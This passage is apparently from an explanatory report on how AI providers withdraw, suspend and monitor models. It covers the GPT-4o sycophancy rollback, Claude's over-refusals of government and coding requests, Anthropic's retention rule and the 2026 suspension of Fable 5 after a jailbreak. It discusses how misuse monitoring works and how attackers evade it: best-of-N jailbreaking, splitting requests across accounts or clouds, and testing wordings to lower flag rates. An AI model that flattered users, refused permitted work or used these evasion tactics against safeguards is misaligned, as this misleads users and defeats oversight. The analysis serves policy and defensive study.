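| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
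| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback and concludes that the model is misbehaving |
| Late Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback is complete for free users; paying users follow |

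OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, which did not require replacing the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces Altman's post of 29 April, in which he said that free users already had the old version while paying users were still waiting for it. For part of that day, users of the same product could therefore get different models under the same name.

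OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and add an optional trial phase for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, but said it would announce even subtle changes in future.

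The rollback was fast compared with the other cases, and OpenAI had an older version that many people had already used. Switching back could not undo the advice users had received over those five days. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people acted on that advice, and the company's review gives no estimate. To find them, OpenAI would have had to search private conversations for flattery, which would have been far more intrusive than switching models.

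### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

Users can also lose a model when its provider releases a better one. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. Customers who used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

Many ChatGPT users objected. Some had built routines around GPT-4o and found that their prompts now gave different results. Others missed its warmth, and some described the change as losing a friend. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

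A newer model may score higher on tests but be a poor substitute for someone who valued the old one's tone or was used to how it behaved. This makes the fallback that O'Brien and colleagues recommend harder to provide. An insurer can check whether an older model reads claims correctly, but there is no test for whether a lonely user will find a replacement good enough. Users' attachment also made safety decisions harder, because the agreeable manner they missed was similar to the fault OpenAI had tried to correct in April.

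OpenAI later gave users two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In late January 2026 it announced that the model would be withdrawn on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. The notice gave them time to save their conversations and adapt their prompts. A provider could not give that much notice in an emergency, so customers who need continuity have to prepare a substitute in advance.

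### The Pentagon dispute over remote shutoff

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran ChatGPT on systems it controlled. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in court over whether a developer could remove a model the military was using.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused, but offered to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting military operations. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War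 Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

In a court filing quoted in The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*, the government claimed that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter its model's behaviour before or during wartime operations. It feared that Anthropic would do this if the company thought the military was crossing one of the company's "red lines".

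Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court statement by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The company said its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, and could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider approved. In an April filing to a federal appeals court, Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

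The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) describes evidence that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or its main contractor. The deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before they replace the old one.

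Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. The company's two prohibitions are therefore only contract terms. If the military broke them, Anthropic could not detect it from logs or stop it by technical means.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and the court noted that the government had backed away from its claim about back-door access. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

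On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result under a broader law, upholding a separate designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026, and other outlets). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but said the law did not require a bad motive.

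The majority also answered the argument about the missing kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, reports the judges' view that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The department could keep an old version that Anthropic could not alter, but the judges said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

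The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that already runs on a military network, but it can train the next one to refuse certain work, or decline to supply that model. A model can also fail a government user without anyone switching it off. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously.

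A contract can also delay a user. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. An officer waiting for that call might regard the requirement as a kind of off switch. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's broader case that a supplier's power to withhold or change a technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

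A customer can block a model in minutes, but may need months to replace one it relies on. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Department of War gave its own units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

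When a model runs in a customer's own environment, the customer therefore holds both the logs and the means of suspension. This protects a military user from its supplier, but it also means that Anthropic could not withdraw Claude Gov if it discovered a dangerous fault, and would have to warn the department and hope that someone there acted. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write a duty to act into such contracts, but the Pentagon feared giving a supplier the right to order a shutdown. The parties could instead require the developer to report faults promptly and name an official on the customer's side who must decide what to do.

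According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

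## June 2026: Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its strongest models

Anthropic could not see what the US military asked Claude Gov. It also stored no prompts or answers from many business customers, because it had agreed to zero data retention (ZDR) for them. On 9 June 2026 it launched its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without that option. To use either one, customers had to let Anthropic or a cloud partner store every prompt and answer for 30 days.

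### Models and customers covered

The rule applies to Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The document lists software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples of such capabilities but gives no test score that a model must reach, so customers cannot predict which future models will qualify. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

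Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Fable is open to everyone but has extra safeguards, which send some requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Most customers saw no change because Anthropic already stored consumer chats, ordinary API requests and conversations in its Enterprise chat product. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud partner. Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode the agreements these customers had already negotiated.

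These organisations could keep ZDR for older models. If a programmer at one of them asked Claude Code for the "best" model, the program chose Opus, according to Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. An organisation that wanted Fable for some of its work could turn on retention for that work alone. How it did so depended on where it bought the model:

| Route | Where the customer turns on retention | Who holds the records, according to Anthropic |
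|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's platform, bought through Amazon | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's Amazon account or project | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | The customer's Google Cloud environment | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | A separate Azure subscription, if the existing one has ZDR | Not specified |

The 30 days are a minimum. Anthropic may keep text longer if the law requires it or if the text is part of a safety investigation, and its general policy allows it to keep flagged text for two years. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases". A reader in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, objected that "almost" would let the company keep data as long as it liked. That overstates the exception, since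 Anthropic listed its grounds for keeping data, but Anthropic alone decides what its systems flag.

### Where Amazon Bedrock customers' data went

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several developers. Before June, AWS did not let those developers see customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock passed many companies' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee.

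At launch, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in your AWS environment", but AWS told them in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

According to AWS's technical documentation, *Data retention*, as it stood on 16 June, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use either model. The documentation stated that AWS shared their prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. If a customer had chosen zero retention, AWS blocked the request and returned an error.

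Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both companies could be right. The data might be stored on Amazon's servers while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. He added that neither company had confirmed this in writing.

AWS later stopped requiring customers to share data with Anthropic. An answer from about late July in *Amazon Bedrock*, a thread on AWS's user forum, still showed "provider_data_share" as the only setting that Fable 5 accepted. About a month later, AWS introduced Fable 5.1, which required a new setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon staff review the text and Anthropic does not receive it. By 23 November, AWS's *Data retention* listed "provider_data_share" as a legacy option that no longer caused sharing.

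AWS has therefore kept the records in its own environment since at least November, and probably since about the start of September. It does not say when sharing stopped or whether Anthropic received any prompts before then. AWS told customers in June that it was sharing the data, so a customer who used Fable 5 on Bedrock that summer should assume that Anthropic may have received its prompts.

Amazon's documents also conflict on how much its staff may read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to text that a classifier has flagged. The November documentation allows AWS to review any request to Fable. A law firm deciding whether to send a client's file would need AWS to state in the contract which rule applies.

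The change makes some misuse harder to detect. An attacker could send half of a campaign's requests through Anthropic's platform and half through Bedrock. If Amazon and Anthropic each hold half of the records, neither can see the whole campaign unless they compare findings. Neither company has described how they would do that.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 left another gap at launch. When a classifier declined a Fable request on Bedrock and Opus answered it, AWS applied the rules for Opus and neither stored the answer nor shared it with Anthropic. The original request was presumably retained, but an investigator could not have seen the reply.

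Companies could also miss an employee turning sharing on. A single command changed the setting for a whole account, and Securosis warned that anyone with a suitable key could send it. Bedrock had two interfaces, and Amazon's activity log recorded changes made through the newer one under a different source name, so a security team that watched only the older name would not have received an alert. AWS offered a way to forbid the setting across an organisation, but Farris wrote that AWS had not published the instructions when the models launched.

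### The promised protections

Anthropic promised ZDR customers that its staff could not read their text by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log would record each time they did. Eligible customers could view entries from that log and encrypt their stored data with a key they controlled.

Anthropic changed some of these promises within seven weeks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* replaced the launch document, and by 26 July it differed on three points:

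| Promise | 10 June | 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewers may read text | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Copying | Reviewers' tools prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Deletion after 30 days | Unless the text is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it | Unless an automated system has flagged the text or the law requires Anthropic to keep it |

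The new wording gives Anthropic more freedom. Anthropic can now read text flagged for harm, not only for serious harm, and the phrase "for example" allows other reasons for reading it. A flag alone can now delay deletion, whereas the June version required an investigation. Anthropic may still use tools that prevent copying, but it no longer promises to.

Anthropic described the system in more detail in a white paper, which Lutkus cites as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Forrester reports that the paper sets out the uses of the data, the safeguards, and the cases in which Anthropic keeps text for longer than 30 days. The help page linked to the paper in June and July, but Anthropic had removed the link by 23 October.

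Customers can test few of these claims themselves. They can confirm that the models reject requests from a ZDR account. They can also enforce deletion by withdrawing their own encryption key after 30 days, except for text that Anthropic has already re-encrypted for longer storage.

The access log is harder to check because Anthropic writes it, and only a fingerprint of the log held outside the company could reveal later changes. A customer also cannot tell whether the list of approved reviewers is short, whether the reviewers' tools prevent copying, or whether Anthropic keeps the text out of training. An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could check all three.

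Anthropic had announced that it had "instituted" the logging of all human access. Lutkus, a cybersecurity lawyer, also asked whether this meant that it had not recorded such access before.

### Anthropic's argument for a retention window

Anthropic says it needs to retain data for 30 days to detect misuse that spans multiple requests. Its examples are espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each version had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

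Of these examples, Best-of-N jailbreaking is the weakest argument for keeping text for 30 days. An attacker's program can send 300 similar versions of a prompt in a few minutes, so a provider that kept text for an hour could often spot the pattern. Espionage is a stronger argument because an attacker might ask for a network scan one week and help sorting stolen files two weeks later, and each request could pass for ordinary work.

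Anthropic also wants to use the records to reduce false alarms, according to Forrester. If a classifier repeatedly blocks harmless questions from chemists, for example, its developers need to see those questions to correct it.

A copy of the help page in lebovic's thread shows that, on launch day, Anthropic published endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. The endorsements were gone from the page by the next day. Anthropic chose them, so they do not indicate how customers in general felt.

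### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the length of the window affects detection. Suppose a hacking campaign sends 300 requests from one account over 30 days. The attackers disguise their purpose, so a classifier has only a 2% chance of flagging each request. An ordinary account also sends 300 requests, and the classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. An account triggers an alarm when it gets four flags within the window.

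The campaign should produce 300 × 0.02 = 6 flags on average, and the ordinary account 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. If each flag is independent of the others, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events, gives the approximate chance of an alarm. With λ as the expected number of flags:

P(at least 4 flags) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

| Case | Expected flags | Chance of an alarm |
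|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 30-day window | 6 | 85% |
| Ordinary account, 30-day window | 0.3 | 0.027% |
| Campaign, a single 3-day window | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Campaign split over ten accounts, 30-day window | 0.6 per account | 0.3% per account |

With a 30-day window, the provider would probably catch the campaign, but it would also raise about 270 false alarms per million ordinary accounts. If it divided the month into ten separate 3-day windows, its chance of catching the campaign would be only about 3%. A rolling 3-day window would raise that chance to roughly 9%.

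Splitting the campaign across ten accounts would protect the attackers about as well as the short retention window. Even with 30 days of records, the chance of an alarm on at least one account would be about 3%, and that alarm would expose only a tenth of the campaign. Retention therefore helps against this tactic only if the provider can link the accounts.

The provider could make up for a shorter window by lowering the threshold. If two flags within 3 days triggered an alarm, the provider would catch the campaign about 73% of the time over the month. But it would also get about 4,400 false alarms per million ordinary accounts, some 16 times as many as before. In this example, the main benefit of the longer window is that far fewer innocent users come under suspicion.

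The calculation gives no particular reason to choose 30 days. If the campaign continued at the same pace for 60 days, a 60-day window would catch it more than 99% of the time, but false alarms would rise to about 3,400 per million accounts unless the provider also raised the threshold.

### Limits of the calculation

The alarm in this example only counts flags, so it would still work if the provider deleted each prompt right after classifying it. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers. The calculation therefore supports keeping those results for 30 days, but keeping the text needs a separate justification.

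One such reason is that someone has to check the alarms. If ten of a million accounts were running campaigns, the provider would receive eight or nine correct alarms and about 270 false ones, and it would need the text to tell them apart. It could meet part of that need by storing only flagged requests, as Google Cloud does for most of its own models. But a reviewer who saw four suspicious requests without the other 296 might confuse a security consultant with a thief.

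If the provider discovers a new kind of attack on 20 June, it can also search the stored text for earlier examples. A classifier's old results would not help if the classifier had not recognised the attack. A monitor can also examine together requests that would not be flagged individually, and Brown and colleagues' experiments support giving it a user's earlier prompts.

The original calculation assumes that flags are independent, so it leaves out the largest source of false alarms. A classifier that misjudges one question from a security consultant will probably misjudge the next, because the consultant keeps asking similar questions. Suppose that 1,000 of the million accounts belong to such consultants and the classifier flags their requests as often as it flags attackers' requests. About 850 of these accounts would set off the alarm, more than three times the number of false alarms in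 the original calculation.

Accounts also differ in how many requests they send. An insurer's claims program might send 3,000 in a month. Even if its requests were flagged at the ordinary rate of 0.001, it would have a 35% chance of collecting at least four flags. A provider would have to adjust the threshold for each customer's volume, and an attacker inside a large company could then hide among the company's harmless requests.

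Attackers could also adapt by testing different wordings on spare accounts first. If the classifier then flagged only 0.5% of their requests, the chance of an alarm would fall from 85% to under 7%.

The calculation also leaves out the harm done before the alarm. At ten requests a day, the campaign would take 20 days on average to collect four flags, and by then the attackers might have finished stealing the data. Even if the records came too late to stop the attack, they would help investigators identify the victims and work out what the attackers took.

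These figures are invented. Anthropic has not published the real ones, such as how often its classifiers flag ordinary accounts or how many campaigns it detected only after two or three weeks. Without them, outsiders can accept that a retention window helps and still doubt that it needs to last 30 days.

### Customers' objections

Microsoft sold Fable 5 to customers but did not let its employees use it. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* cites a 10 June report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft's lawyers were still studying the retention rule and were concerned about confidential information and customers' data. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* adds that the restriction applied to the model list in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Employees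 could still use other Claude models there because zero data retention (ZDR) applied to them.

The lawyers may have worried more about the two years for which Anthropic can keep flagged text than about the 30 days. Techzine's *Microsoft is exploring the use of Claude Fable* reports that the two-year period prompted the review. Microsoft writes a lot of security software, so its programmers' ordinary work could plausibly trigger a classifier for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that neither company had responded to its request for comment.

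Lawyers, doctors and banks have legal duties that depend on who can see their records. Lutkus warned lawyers that anything they sent to Fable would be retained and that Anthropic's staff might read it if a classifier flagged it. He wrote that the promised protections had value but were not equivalent to zero retention. A healthcare customer on Bedrock asked whether its existing privacy agreement with AWS was enough or it now needed one with Anthropic as well. InfoQ noted that such an agreement might not yet exist. Anthropic has since listed the setups in which customers with a health-privacy agreement can use Covered Models.

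European companies had to consider that Anthropic might also receive their data. If Anthropic could read prompts sent through Bedrock, it became a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on another supplier's behalf. Customers would then have to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for using the data. One German user quoted by InfoQ called the rule a "deal breaker".

Farris also pointed to the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Amazon is also an American company, so the law already applied to data on Bedrock. The larger change was that prompts would now be stored, so the authorities could demand them.

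Forrester warned companies that their data could be retained through a supplier's use of Fable. An insurer might refuse to use the model, for example, but its claims software supplier could switch to it overnight. Policyholders' details would then be kept in a 30-day log that the insurer had never approved. Forrester advised companies to make suppliers disclose which models they use and how long those models' operators keep data.

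Forrester also noted that the 30-day retention period matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. It suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, because Anthropic already kept ordinary API data for 30 days.

Anthropic first replied that it would not use the text to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety. This addressed the fear that a company's secrets might appear in a future model's answers, but it did not help a bank that could not lawfully let outsiders read certain records for any purpose. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that many regulated firms objected to having Anthropic's employees as reviewers, because only certain people may see privileged legal documents or drug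 safety reports. These firms already had staff with the necessary clearance and training.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a somewhat different account, in which businesses were used to monitoring their own staff and wanted help monitoring AI agents, but worried about whether Anthropic's automated systems met their regulators' standards. Anthropic responded by letting customers control how their data gets reviewed.

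Anthropic began to relax the rule less than three months after introducing it. It offered temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for the Fable models to eligible customers only, while it prepared a system for storing the records in a customer's own cloud. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated the change in September by describing it as a reversal. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. 30-day retention remained the default for everyone else.

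## June and July 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Customers had had three days to consider Anthropic's retention rule for these models. According to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*, no leading AI company was previously known to have taken a public model offline on the US government's instruction. Fable returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier that blocked harmless requests more often.

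### From launch to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show powerful new models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order arrives at 5:21 p.m. in Washington; Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
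| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable returned on the 19th.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a republished Financial Times article, reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

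The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

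The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but mentions no deadline.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

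The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. US export rules generally treat a person as foreign if they are neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa would therefore lose access, while an American in Paris could keep it.

Anthropic could not tell these two users apart. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can divide its users in several ways, but most of them reveal little about nationality:

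| Basis for cutting access | What the provider checks | Problem under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address | Foreign nationals live in the United States, and users can disguise their location |
| Billing country | Payment details | A US company may employ foreign nationals |
| Organisation | API key | One key may serve people of many nationalities |
| Person | Account or safety identifier | Neither one establishes nationality |
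| Verified nationality | Passport or residence document | The provider must collect documents before the order arrives |

Even a passport check on every account holder would have missed many users. If an insurer's claims program sends all its requests with one API key, Anthropic has to rely on the insurer to check its employees' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls based on the nationality of people who use AI.

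Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, as OpenAI in 2023 let Italian users declare that they were adults. But a foreign spy would lie, and Anthropic risked prosecution if the government considered the check inadequate. Collecting passports from everyone would be more reliable, but it would link the prompts that Anthropic stores to verified identities, and a leak or a court order could expose both.

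The restriction on foreign employees could also have slowed the repair because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, the order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that people drafting the June executive order had discussed barring foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

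On 26 June, Commerce eased the order by approving organisations instead of checking individuals. Lutnick's second letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could enforce the exemptions with its existing keys and accounts. Lutnick could change the list at any time, so Anthropic also had to be able to remove an organisation's access.

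This worked for Mythos because Anthropic already limited it to selected partners. Fable was open to the public, and the second letter left its restrictions in place. Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls altogether.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) notes that shutting the models down for everyone may also have served a political purpose. However, the first order left Anthropic few other options, because even a service limited to US companies would have violated it if one of their foreign employees sent a prompt.

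### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick did not explain in his June letter why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable uses the same underlying model, so a serious flaw in its safeguards could have given the public some of that ability.

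Anthropic tested whether the Amazon report had revealed such a hole. It gave the same tasks to older and weaker models and compared the results:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had found.
- In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic listed could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

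If these results are right, other available models could have supplied everything Fable gave an attacker in the reported cases. The results do not rule out a more harmful use of the same jailbreak, such as against a harder target where Fable would do better than the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but outsiders cannot easily check this while the details remain private.

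Anthropic sets its safety classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin. In Anthropic's account, a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor and said testers had found no universal jailbreak by 30 June.

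Other evidence suggests the danger was limited. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before the order. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

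Anthropic had a strong financial interest in calling the jailbreak minor. TimesLIVE's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed the previous month to sell shares to the public. An independent comparison of the models, using the same report, would have been more convincing than either side's claims.

### The new classifier

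Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that CAISI confirmed this figure, but Anthropic's announcement attributes only general praise of the safeguards to CAISI.

A persistent attacker could still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts, since a best-of-N attack needs only one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% rate applies only to the technique in the report, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles other jailbreaks.

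In exchange, the new classifier wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Before the suspension, it had said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, and an updated figure would help customers judge how much the fix affects them. A programmer whose request is blocked receives a notice and an answer from Opus instead of the stronger model.

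Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposal, reviewers would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. How many kinds of harmful task it works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
4. How easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. Government officials could use the same scale and still disagree, since they might judge the capability by what Fable could do next rather than by what the report demonstrated. Anthropic promised to immediately begin deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, but did not name a score at which it would withdraw a model.

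### What the suspension prevented

While Fable was offline, nobody could use the jailbreak on it through Anthropic or its partners. Attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced the results, and they kept any output they had already obtained from Fable.

The suspension gave Anthropic about two and a half weeks to build and test the new classifier without further attacks on the public model. Anthropic might have been able to do the same work with Fable online, for example by sending every request involving software security to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready. That would have frustrated many programmers but kept Fable available for everything else. The order did not allow this because it covered all uses of the model.

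Nobody outside Anthropic and the government can say whether the suspension stopped an attack. Anthropic's retained records might contain part of the answer, because investigators could have searched them for earlier uses of the jailbreak. Fable had been public for only three days when it went offline, so none of its records had reached their normal 30-day deletion date. In its June statement, Anthropic defended the retention rule on the grounds that it helped the company research jailbreaks, but its announcement on 30 June gave no results from such a search. The case for the shutdown would be stronger if several attackers had used the technique than if nobody else had.

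The suspension also took the models away from people who defend computer systems. CEPA argues that this hurt them, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that US allies were supposed to be using the technology for cyber defence at the time. Mythos had gone to selected partners for this purpose. Any security gained by denying attackers the models has to be weighed against delays in defenders finding vulnerabilities, and the size of both effects is unknown.

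### Effects on customers and foreign governments

Anthropic asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access for all users in all regions. Vercel, which gives programmers one connection to many companies' models, suspended Fable too. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return.

Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms first and promised to bring it back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, so how long customers waited could depend on where they accessed the model. Under the new terms, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable from 1 to 7 July, and after that they had to use credits.

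The disruption was limited because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available and most businesses had had too little time to build anything around Fable. A government order to withdraw a model that companies had used for a year would have interrupted work at many more of them.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, nevertheless claimed serious harm. The Next Web (2026) reported that it sued the government on 23 June and asked a court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the legal complaint, which called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform". Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. These are a plaintiff's allegations about a model that had been on sale for three days, rather than independent measurements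 of its losses.

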